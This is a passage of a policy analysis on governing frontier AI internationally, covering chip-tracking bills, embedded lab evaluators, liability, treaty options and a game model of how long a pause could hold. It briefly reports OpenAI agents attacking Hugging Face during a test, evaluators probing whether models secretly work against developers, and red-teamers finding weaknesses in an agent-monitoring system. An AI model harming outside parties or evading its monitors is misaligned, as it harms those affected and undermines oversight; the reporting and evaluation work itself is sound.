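In the late 1980s, while still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments also ran trial inspections at their own factories and military sites. British trials helped develop managed access, which lets a site cover unrelated papers and equipment while inspectors check what they came to see.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol lowered the cost of joining for poorer countries. China and India stayed out in 1987 because they expected to need cheap refrigerators and saw no reason to pay for expensive new gases. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching to those gases. It began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined, and both did within two years.

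### Tracking chips

For AI, the preparation closest to becoming law is a check on where American chips go. The Chip Security Act would give the US Commerce Department a year to require a way to detect whether an exported AI chip has gone to a forbidden destination. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet voted on the final bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

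The industry's trade association had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, though they put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The requirement may be weak. The committee's text did not make location tracking compulsory and let the Commerce Department waive some rules. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits would satisfy the requirement. A smuggler who knows the date of an audit can bring the chips back for that day.

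The Act also covers only exports, while most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. It would help American officials find smuggled chips but would give China no information about American data centres. An agreement between the two countries would also need a registry of chips inside the United States. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report their largest training runs and clusters, but President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025.

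Chips sold before the rule would remain hard to trace. If the world's AI compute tripled every year, these chips would make up only a ninth of total compute two years after the rule began. But they would still exist, and a secret project would need a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the total.

Nvidia has shown that one company can impose tracking without a law. On 30 November it said that firms outside the United States that rent out its chips must use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring software. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the software covers more than 100,000 processors, which is about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips by Koopmanschap and Barten's count. Nvidia gave no timetable and made the announcement three days before senators questioned its chief executive about smuggling.

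### Informants, known sites and research

Rewards for informants could improve verification at little public cost. In May the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report chip smuggling between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines. The bill then went to the House, and it would require officials to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Scher points to a similar scheme run by the American financial regulator, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also offer asylum to informants and their families, which matters more in a country where informing on a state project means prison.

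Governments could also keep large clusters in known sites by steering small buyers towards rented computing, as Barnett advises. The United States could start this alone through export licences. Universities and small firms would bear much of the burden, because they would depend on a computing provider for equipment they might rather own.

Research on verification would take longer. Ansari cites estimates of up to eight years for monitoring built into chips. Daley doubts that AI can wait for a research programme as long as the twenty-year seismic one, and proposes short cycles of joint testing, which might begin as parallel national or unofficial exercises. The testers would agree in advance which kinds of cheating to simulate, disclose who pays them and publish their margins of error. That would make it harder for opponents to invent a new technical doubt whenever an agreement was close.

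This research would also reduce the forgone benefit. Barnett notes that without trusted monitoring, states might have to switch off even the AI that people already use.

### Outside evaluators at the laboratories

Evaluators inside the companies can see things that satellite images and chip counts can't show. They also give outside scientists evidence about how models behave before release. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026).

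Anthropic's terms for METR are looser. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company hardware, offices and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. Other evaluators have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity group, needs permission to publish.

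OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward.

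The access OpenAI gives evaluators falls short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with staff outside an approved list. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The blogger thezvi welcomes the programme in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

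Financial ties can compromise evaluators too. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should inspect a lab they have other significant business with.

Limited access can still be useful. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. But such access requires the companies' consent. A law could remove that requirement, as the law did for nuclear power. Scher notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

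The expense is modest by the industry's standards. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, less than 0.01% of OpenAI's reported valuation of $852 billion in March.

### Liability, incident reports and scientific panels

Liability rules make a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to prevent accidents even when no regulator is watching. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Courts may take years to decide such a case. The EU has gone further by treating software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system sold after 9 December 2026 do not have to prove that its maker was careless.

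Liability works less well for the largest harms. A company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage, so the most it can lose in a lawsuit is a tenth of the harm. Governments would have to add insurance requirements or direct limits, and any government with a large market could do so without waiting for others.

Incident reporting would cost less and could start sooner. A legislature could require it within months, and California already requires it of the largest developers. Barnett wants companies to also report capabilities and stocks of chips. Regular reports would show whether failures were becoming more common, which a handful of voluntary disclosures cannot.

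Scientific panels can then assess the reports. The International AI Safety Report already does some of this, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a 40-member scientific panel. A panel can establish what happened at Hugging Face more easily than it can estimate the odds of extinction. Better evidence about present systems would narrow some disagreements, but experts would still have to extrapolate to systems that nobody has built.

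### Few actors and smaller sacrifices

Policy can more easily keep the number of frontier developers small than reduce it. The MATCH Act, which Congress has attached to the same defence bill, would restrict the sale of chipmaking tools to China. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the rules to foreign companies. Dutch cooperation matters most, and the restriction would be expensive for ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

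Limits on releasing the weights of dangerous models would keep their capabilities from spreading. The American government has already shown that it can hold back closed models. In June it asked OpenAI to restrict a release, and Anthropic withdrew access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over a Commerce Department directive, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). But according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*, the White House testing framework would exempt open-weight models, whose release nobody can undo. An American limit also wouldn't cover Chinese open-weight developers, so the American and Chinese governments would both have to act.

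Shared access to benefits is the nearest equivalent to the ozone fund. A country that gave up training its own frontier models could receive cheap use of someone else's, and help applying them to medicine or farming. The owner could offer this alone and begin within a year, because the models already exist. But the country would have reason to fear losing access, since Anthropic has withdrawn two models at a government's direction. A credible offer would need a guarantee of supply, perhaps from several owners.

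### Ranking the conditions

The table ranks the conditions by how far policy could improve them. The order is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Rank | Condition | Main policies | Time | Main cost | Who could act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verifiability | Chip registry, location checks, known sites, research | One to two years for tracking, up to eight for monitoring inside chips | Small for software checks, large for new chips | The United States for its own chips |
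| 2 | Industry interest | Binding rules, liability | Months to pass, years to test in court | Compliance and damages | Any government with a large market |
| 3 | Scientific agreement | Incident reports, outside evaluators, panels | Months to begin, years to persuade | Tens of millions of dollars | Any government or laboratory |
| 4 | Few actors | Controls on chipmaking tools, limits on weights | Months, then constant upkeep | Lost sales, fewer open models | Nobody for long |
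| 5 | Substitutes and forgone benefit | Shared access, continued use of existing models | About a year to begin | Possibly billions of dollars | The owners of leading models |
| 6 | Military value | Better defences, tests of unreliable weapons | Unknown | High | Nobody |

Verifiability ranks first because it has the most room to improve and several of the steps that would improve it need no foreign consent. Industry interest ranks second because one law can bind every competitor in a market. The fourth and fifth conditions depend more on people abroad, who may copy a model or refuse an offer of access.

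Military value comes last because a government cannot remove by law an advantage that its rival sees. It can make particular attacks less useful, as gas masks did for poison gas. For example, cyberattacks would gain less if software makers used AI to repair flaws faster than attackers could find them. But defenders would want the most capable models too, so better defence could increase demand for frontier AI. Tests showing that AI disobeys orders could also lower AI's military value, though perhaps only for a time.

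Military value also determines how well the other conditions must be met. Suppose a government would gain L by secretly breaking an agreement. If inspectors caught it in time, both sides would resume racing, and the government would be worse off by c than if both had kept the agreement. If p is the probability of being caught, cheating is not worthwhile when (1 − p)L is less than pc, which means p is greater than L/(L + c). If c is 2 and L is 5, inspectors need a 71% chance of catching the cheating. If L is 50, they need a 96% chance, which is above the IAEA's target for its most sensitive material.

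A government that expected to win the race would not mind resuming it, so c would be zero or less and no inspection system could deter that government.

### Whether the machinery could be abused

The power to find every AI chip and enter every laboratory could be abused. Barnett observes that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it, and gives this as a reason to build that infrastructure early. But a government could also use it to favour a friendly company or suppress research it disliked. Scher's list of ways to check compliance with a research ban includes monitoring software on employees' computers, sting operations and lie detectors. Steering small buyers towards rented computing would let a few cloud companies cut them off.

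Evaluators can also leak secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Designers can limit some of these powers. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Fleet Intelligence runs on the customer's own machines, that anyone can inspect its code, and that it cannot switch a chip off. But safeguards against abuse can also make cheating easier. Jacobs thought the software would do little against smuggling as long as customers could decline it. Barnett wants future chips to stop working unless their location is verified. That would be much harder to evade, but it would give whoever ran the checks something close to an off-switch.

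Power would not be widely spread without the machinery either. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading laboratories can already change global security faster than states can write rules. The choice is partly between power that companies hold without supervision and power that governments hold under whatever courts and legislatures they have. This argument for building the machinery is more persuasive in countries with independent courts.

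### Whether leverage drives the other side away

Export controls give the United States something to bargain with, but they may also lead China to believe that any American proposal to control AI is meant to keep it behind. In July 2025, two months after lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained tracking or shut-off features. Nvidia denied that they did. Location checks might one day reassure both sides, but they were already causing suspicion.

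Supporters of the controls can answer that China would have little reason to bargain if it could buy everything it wanted, and that it has kept talking despite them. This is a good argument for controls that a president can relax in return for concessions, but a weaker one for controls fixed in law. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed an export bill in January because he thought it would limit the president's freedom in dealing with China.

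The AI Overwatch Act, the third bill attached to the defence package, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, during which an American president could not easily offer them in exchange for inspections. Tracking leaves more room for a deal because a government that can see where chips go can sell more of them at less risk, but China would probably also want to know where the United States' own chips are.

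## Which kinds of international agreement fit the conditions

Chip tracking would help almost any agreement on AI, but the other requirements vary. A hotline for reporting accidents needs little more than two governments willing to answer it, while a ban on more capable models needs most of the six conditions at once. Emery-Xu and colleagues think four arrangements could work where states want AI for military purposes: non-proliferation, an international monopoly, dominance by one power, and verified limits on development.

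### Non-proliferation with norms of use

Under non-proliferation, a small club of powers keeps a technology and stops others from getting it. Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, NPT+, adds norms for how members use the technology and compensation for countries that go without it. For AI, the compensation might be access to the club's models over the internet.

A club of states that tries to keep a technology from others depends on there being few actors and on the club controlling an input. It can work even when the technology has high military value, because that value gives members more reason to keep others out. It needs less checking than a limit on development, since officials can track goods across borders without entering one another's laboratories. A single breach also does less harm, because the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

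The historical record is strongest for this option. Besides the NPT, groups of exporting states restrict trade in missiles, chemicals and dual-use goods, and do not need the consent of the countries they refuse to supply.

Such regimes tend to weaken, however, because sellers want customers and governments give in to them when the threat fades. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced CoCom, their strict system of export controls against communist countries, with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. Powerful states also make exceptions for their allies. For most of the 1980s, the United States kept sending aid to Pakistan despite knowing about its nuclear programme, because it wanted help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

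A further problem for AI is that likely members of the club give the technology away. Chinese developers publish the weights of models that are only months behind the best. The nuclear powers promise in Article I of the NPT not to hand their weapons to anyone, and a similar promise for AI would have to cover publication.

Non-proliferation also leaves the club's members free to race one another. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it the most feasible of the multilateral options, but they argue it is not enough if members can always gain by cutting corners on safety.

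### A monopoly shared by all or held by one

Under an international monopoly, a single international body would control the most advanced AI development. The model is the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which proposed giving an international authority control of uranium and thorium from the mine onwards. The report predicted endless disputes if inspectors had to separate acceptable nuclear work from unacceptable work. If only the authority were allowed to do dangerous work, any such work elsewhere would be a breach. For AI, the body might control the supply of advanced chips and run the only large training centres.

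An international monopoly on frontier AI needs a concentrated supply chain and scientists who agree that the danger justifies such a large transfer of power. States would also have to give up their own frontier AI, and companies would lose their main product. The only close precedent is the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union refused. Supporters sometimes call their proposal a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but CERN has never had the sole right to do particle physics.

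A monopoly could also fail after governments created it, because any state that captured the body would control everything it had built. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two possible protections. Training runs might require digital keys from several governments, or the body might put its data centres where any major power could destroy them.

Dominance by one power requires no agreement. One state or company would pull so far ahead that nobody could compete, perhaps because its AI sped up its research. Dominance needs a concentrated industry and a lead that keeps growing. The nearest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build one, but it did so within four years.

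AI leads have been much shorter than that. A rival that expected to be shut out permanently might also attack before the leader's advantage became decisive. If the leader succeeded, nobody could restrain it, and it could still lose control of its own AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues see no reason to assume that a dominant AI power would be as restrained as the United States was with the bomb.

### Verified limits on development

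Of the options, verified limits deal most directly with a dangerous race between the United States and China, because they bind the leading powers themselves. They also need the most favourable conditions, and there is no clear precedent for great powers limiting a powerful weapon that has no substitute.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, governments would have to know how soon inspectors could detect a violation, how soon the violator could benefit, and whether anyone could stop the violator in between. They would also ask where they would stand if the agreement collapsed. These questions are easier to settle before one country is far ahead, because a leader has more to lose. A limit could even increase the danger by holding many competitors just short of a breakthrough, where each is tempted to cheat.

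Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft of such a treaty in November 2025. Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence or allow anyone in their territory to do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It also treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

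Article III concerns a technical body that runs the system. An executive council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Articles IV to IX restrict training, chips and research, and set out how to check compliance. Article XI provides a process for settling disputes. Article XII covers "protective actions", which members could take to try to stop a forbidden project. They would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, but could then disrupt the project by other means.

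The table gives the draft's main limits.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Any permitted training | Above 10²² operations | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Any training | Below 10²² operations | Free |
| Owning a cluster of chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a monitored facility |

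The limit on clusters makes the limits on training harder to break. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations at 40% of full speed. They could pass 10²² in 18 days, so small violations would still be possible under the draft. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a job that takes those chips five years now would take them about a week five years from now, so the draft also restricts research.

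Scher and colleagues think the agreement would have to be global. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They concede that the political will does not exist, and they propose to start with transparency measures and build up.

**Plan A.** The AI Futures Project would let AI advance much further before stopping it. Its *AI 2040* is a recommendation in the form of a scenario, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. As *Agreements Have a Clock* summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in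 audited clusters, and research becomes transparent.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, calls joint regulation of AI the plan's linchpin. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let each country take time over safety without fearing that the other was racing ahead. According to Axios's *First look* (2026), the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries.

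Plan A requires a smaller sacrifice than the draft treaty. According to the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth in the scenario roughly doubles every year despite the slowdown, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The later date also gives engineers time to develop ways to check compliance. But by 2035 the two governments would have to stop improving systems far more useful in war than today's. Plan A has people build superintelligence in 2040, so it does not depend on the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. Semafor reports that critics who support faster AI development dismiss that idea.

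### How long a pause could hold

A pause tempts each country to keep working in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* models how long two rivals might resist that temptation, in an example where the follower is six months behind and the pause lasts 36 months. The game has four steps:

1. **Entry.** The leader proposes an amount of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0.
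2. **Monitoring cost.** If the follower accepts, each country pays 27m in advance. Here m is the rate at which monitoring would expose a secret project, in discoveries a month.
3. **Secret advance.** Each country secretly chooses whether to pause or carry on. If both pause, each gets 2.5. If only one carries on and nobody responds in time, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.
4. **Response window.** The other country has w months to discover the project and respond. If it does, it restarts its own programme, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheat then also gets 1.0.

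The payoffs are based on the assumptions that survival is worth 1 and control of the future is worth 4, which the countries split equally unless one breaks away. The assumed probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

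The chance that monitoring misses a secret project for the whole window is e^(−mw). Cheating is worth 3.2 if the project is missed and 1.0 if it is caught, so its expected value is 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw). Both countries have already paid for the monitoring, so its cost does not affect the choice. Pausing is worth 2.5, which is at least as good as cheating if mw is at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383.

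A country will also refuse to join if monitoring costs it more than it gains from cooperating. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so the monitoring cost, 27m, cannot exceed 1.5, and m cannot exceed 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

At the start of the pause, a secret programme in the follower country would need 12 months to catch up. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a programme that began later would go faster. This window shrinks to 8.6 months after a year, 7.1 months after a year and a half, and 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, cooperation would no longer be worth the monitoring needed to deter cheating.

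The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Restarting a programme takes two months | 10.9 |
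| The leader would get 55% of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation never starts |

The gains from safety research and cheaper monitoring cannot be added together, because both are measured from month 18.9. Halving the monitoring cost is enough to reach month 31.8, the limit in this example, without any extra safety research. Only 4.2 months of the pause would then remain, so the leader would restart before a secret programme could catch up.

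Safety research helps by making cooperation more valuable. In a simulated 36-month pause, matched research cuts the probability of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% assumed in the game, so month 25.5 depends on both a simulated figure and a chosen one.

Compute growth and the cost of monitoring affect the date most. The payoffs also matter, and the paper gives no evidence for the values it assigns to survival and control. If the simulation's own risks replace the chosen ones, cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to a breach, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone.

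The model's standard for deterrence is also low. At the start of the pause, the least monitoring that deters cheating has only a 32% chance of exposing a cheat in time. A 90% chance, which nuclear inspectors aim for, would require six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even when cooperation can hold, it isn't guaranteed, because racing is also stable if each side expects the other to race.

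Plan A's pause would last 60 months, nearly twice as long as the latest date in the table. The dates depend on the example's assumptions, so they do not prove that Plan A would fail. They do suggest that negotiators should concentrate on limiting new chips, because the window shrinks only as compute grows, and a limit would slow or stop that. The model also leaves out the monetary cost of exposing secrets, so it probably makes inspections look cheaper than they are.

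The model also complicates the advice to agree before one country gets far ahead, because a small lead makes the leader more willing to accept limits but leaves it less time to respond to a breach. The United States now has a much larger share of compute than China, a situation similar to the main example. If China catches up in compute, an agreement might become more attractive to the United States but harder to enforce.

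### Lighter agreements

Governments that cannot agree on limits can still agree on smaller steps, such as an incident channel for warning each other of accidents and asking about suspicious events. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies. Neither step reduced either side's forces, so the military value of those forces was no obstacle to agreement.

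A communication channel fails if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A government also has to know what happened before it can explain it. OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents.

A framework treaty commits its members to cooperate in general and leaves limits to later protocols. This approach worked for ozone, where limits followed a general convention within three years. The climate convention of 1992 led to binding cuts for industrial countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol. A framework treaty needs few favourable conditions to begin, but its protocols need as many as any other agreement that sets limits.

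The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it, but China did not. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It may be useful for deployed applications, but it excludes national defence and so offers no route to limits on military AI.

**Certification and trade.** *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and others, proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each country's regulator enforced common standards. Other countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries.

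In 2021 the American aviation authority decided that Mexico's regulator fell short of international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the regulator passed a new review in 2023. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, began as a G7 initiative and has grown to 40 members.

Certification mainly needs large markets and industry support, since exporters that want to sell in those markets would press their own governments to qualify. Inspectors would examine regulators and their records, which is easier than examining every laboratory. But an importing country that banned uncertified American models would lose many of the best ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues also think such trade rules cannot control military projects, which do not depend on foreign customers.

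**A coalition without the major powers.** In November 2006, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, so Norway invited willing states to talks outside the convention. In February 2007, 46 states promised a treaty by the end of 2008, and 107 adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008. The process worked because no state had a veto and most participants could do without the weapons.

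The treaty had some effect on countries outside it. The last American manufacturer stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, partly because of the stigma. But the United States still sent large numbers of them to Ukraine in 2023, so stigma did not outweigh military need.

A similar coalition on frontier AI would lack the two countries that train nearly all the leading models. It could have more leverage than the cluster munitions group if it included the Netherlands and South Korea, which supply essential chipmaking machines and memory. But both would have to risk losing their largest customers and damaging their relations with Washington, which South Korea depends on for its defence. A coalition treaty fits autonomous weapons better, since members could at least refuse to buy them.

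### What the United States and China have agreed

After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the American government announced an AI incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). China calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). The channel is among the lightest agreements. The dialogue is lighter than a framework treaty because it commits neither country to a common text or later limits.

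The two governments' Shenzhen summit in November produced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent described. If China shares that understanding, it joins the 2024 statement on nuclear launch decisions as a norm of use of the kind found in NPT+. Nobody has proposed a way to check it.

AI lacks the other half of NPT+, cooperation between the leading powers to stop the technology spreading. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries because both already had them. American export controls on AI chips aim instead to hold back China, the country most likely to become the second to develop advanced AI. A joint non-proliferation regime would require the United States to accept China as a partner in controlling AI, and China to stop its companies publishing their strongest models.

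The table rates how much each type of agreement depends on each of the six conditions. High means the agreement would probably fail without the condition, and low means the condition matters little. The ratings are judgements based on the precedents and arguments above.

| Type | Few actors | Verifiability | Substitutes or small sacrifice | Industry support | Low military value | Scientific agreement | Fit with AI in late 2026 |
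|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Some | Low | Low | Some | Low | Low | Good, and already begun |
| Framework treaty | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Some | Good for starting talks, weak on limits |
| Certification tied to trade | Some | Some | Some | High | Low | Some | Fair for civilian AI |
| Coalition without major powers | Low | Some | High | Some | High | Low | Poor for frontier models, fair for some weapons |
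| Non-proliferation with norms of use | High | Some | Some | Some | Low | Some | Fair, if open-weight releases stop |
| Verified limits on development | High | High | High | Some | High | High | Poor, but best for large training runs |
| International monopoly | High | Some | High | High | High | High | Poor |
| Dominance by one power | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Poor while rivals are months behind |

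## Why verdicts on the governability of AI differ

Verified limits on AI would do the most to stop a dangerous race, but few of the conditions they need exist in late 2026. Analysts who agree on that still advise governments differently. Some expect restriction to fail and recommend preparing society for the harm instead. Others think governments could restrain AI if they prepared soon. A third group thinks it depends on what AI becomes.

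### Preparing for harm instead of preventing it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) for resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread gradually, as electricity did, while organisations learn to use it. They want policymakers to reject nonproliferation, which for them includes chip export controls, licences to build powerful models and bans on publishing weights.

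They doubt that anyone could enforce such rules for long. Many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and as costs fall, governments would have to monitor ever smaller data centres. They also think even a restriction that worked would leave society fragile. If many products relied on a few permitted models, one flaw could expose them all, as flaws in Microsoft Windows exposed computers to worms in the 2000s. If someone then leaked a restricted model, society would have few other defences.

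Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences at the points attackers target. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but spam filters, safer browsers and staff training work against any fraudster. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA can stop attackers whether or not they used AI to plan the attack.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that software for finding security flaws has outperformed people for years and that anyone can download it. Defenders used it well because they could examine their own systems more deeply than attackers could. Restrictions on AI could take such tools from defenders while determined attackers built their own.

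In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) agree that controlling AI's development and spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, but they propose adaptation as a complement to control.

The case for resilience is weakest against AI that escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect concede that nonproliferation would be appealing, and "possibly even a necessary intervention", if AI became a superintelligence. They think such AI is unlikely to catch people unprepared, because a system that misread its instructions would fail in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones. The attack on Hugging Face only partly fits that prediction. OpenAI paused some work afterwards, but its agents had harmed another company during a test, before anyone had given them an important job.

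Resilience also needs governments to act. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it takes legislation, money and cooperation from far more organisations than restriction does, and they call the American government's record on it underwhelming. The objection that an AI treaty is politically unrealistic may therefore also apply to a national programme to protect hospitals and power grids.

### Keeping the option of restraint

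Barnett asks whether governments could restrain AI if they came to believe it was too dangerous. He doesn't claim they believe this now, and he thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today. He argues that restraint is feasible because few companies make advanced chips, and because the United States and China are dominant and could each bring allies into an agreement. He also cites the START treaties, under which two governments that deeply distrusted each other allowed inspectors into nuclear sites.

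He argues that the same fear might lead to enforcement, since leaders worried enough to halt their own AI projects would probably be willing to stop other countries' projects. Baker's study of nuclear verification supports the technical part of this argument, though it also assumes years of preparation.

The strongest argument for preparing early is that if a government loses track of chips and later finds AI dangerous, it may have no remedy, whereas tracking them would only waste some money and inconvenience some buyers if AI proved harmless.

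Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the restrictions themselves do harm by concentrating power and weakening competition. The two camps still agree on several first steps, including incident reports, whistleblower protection and more transparency from developers. They disagree most sharply about open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour releasing them, while Barnett thinks releasing a catastrophically dangerous one would be almost impossible to reverse.

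Barnett's conditional verdict could be right but of little use, because governments may become frightened only after the means of restraint are gone. His plan also becomes more demanding with time, because he thinks a pause longer than a few months would need some restrictions on research.

### Waiting to see what AI becomes

Vermeer thinks the right model for governing AI depends on the form AI takes, so he advises policymakers to watch how it develops while they seek agreement on norms. That way, they avoid building an inspection agency for a technology that may soon not need large data centres, or leaving a dangerous technology to private standards bodies.

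History gives some support to acting without certainty. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that nuclear energy's future looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as AI's does now. They still built institutions, though the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to establish.

The objection to waiting is the Collingridge dilemma. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman notes in Just Security that David Collingridge, who described the dilemma, recommended keeping decisions about technology flexible or reversible rather than trying to predict better. By that standard, someone unsure what AI will become has reason to support Barnett's chip tracking, because a government can abolish a chip register later but cannot recall published model weights.

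### Five assumptions that change the verdict

Verdicts on the governability of AI depend partly on what governments are trying to control. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner separates frontier targets, meaning whatever models are most advanced at the time, from fixed-capability targets, meaning particular abilities such as helping a novice make a dangerous virus. A fixed capability becomes cheaper to reach every year, so Toner considers export controls useless against someone with eight chips in a basement. She considers them more realistic for limiting who can train frontier models, which need very large clusters.

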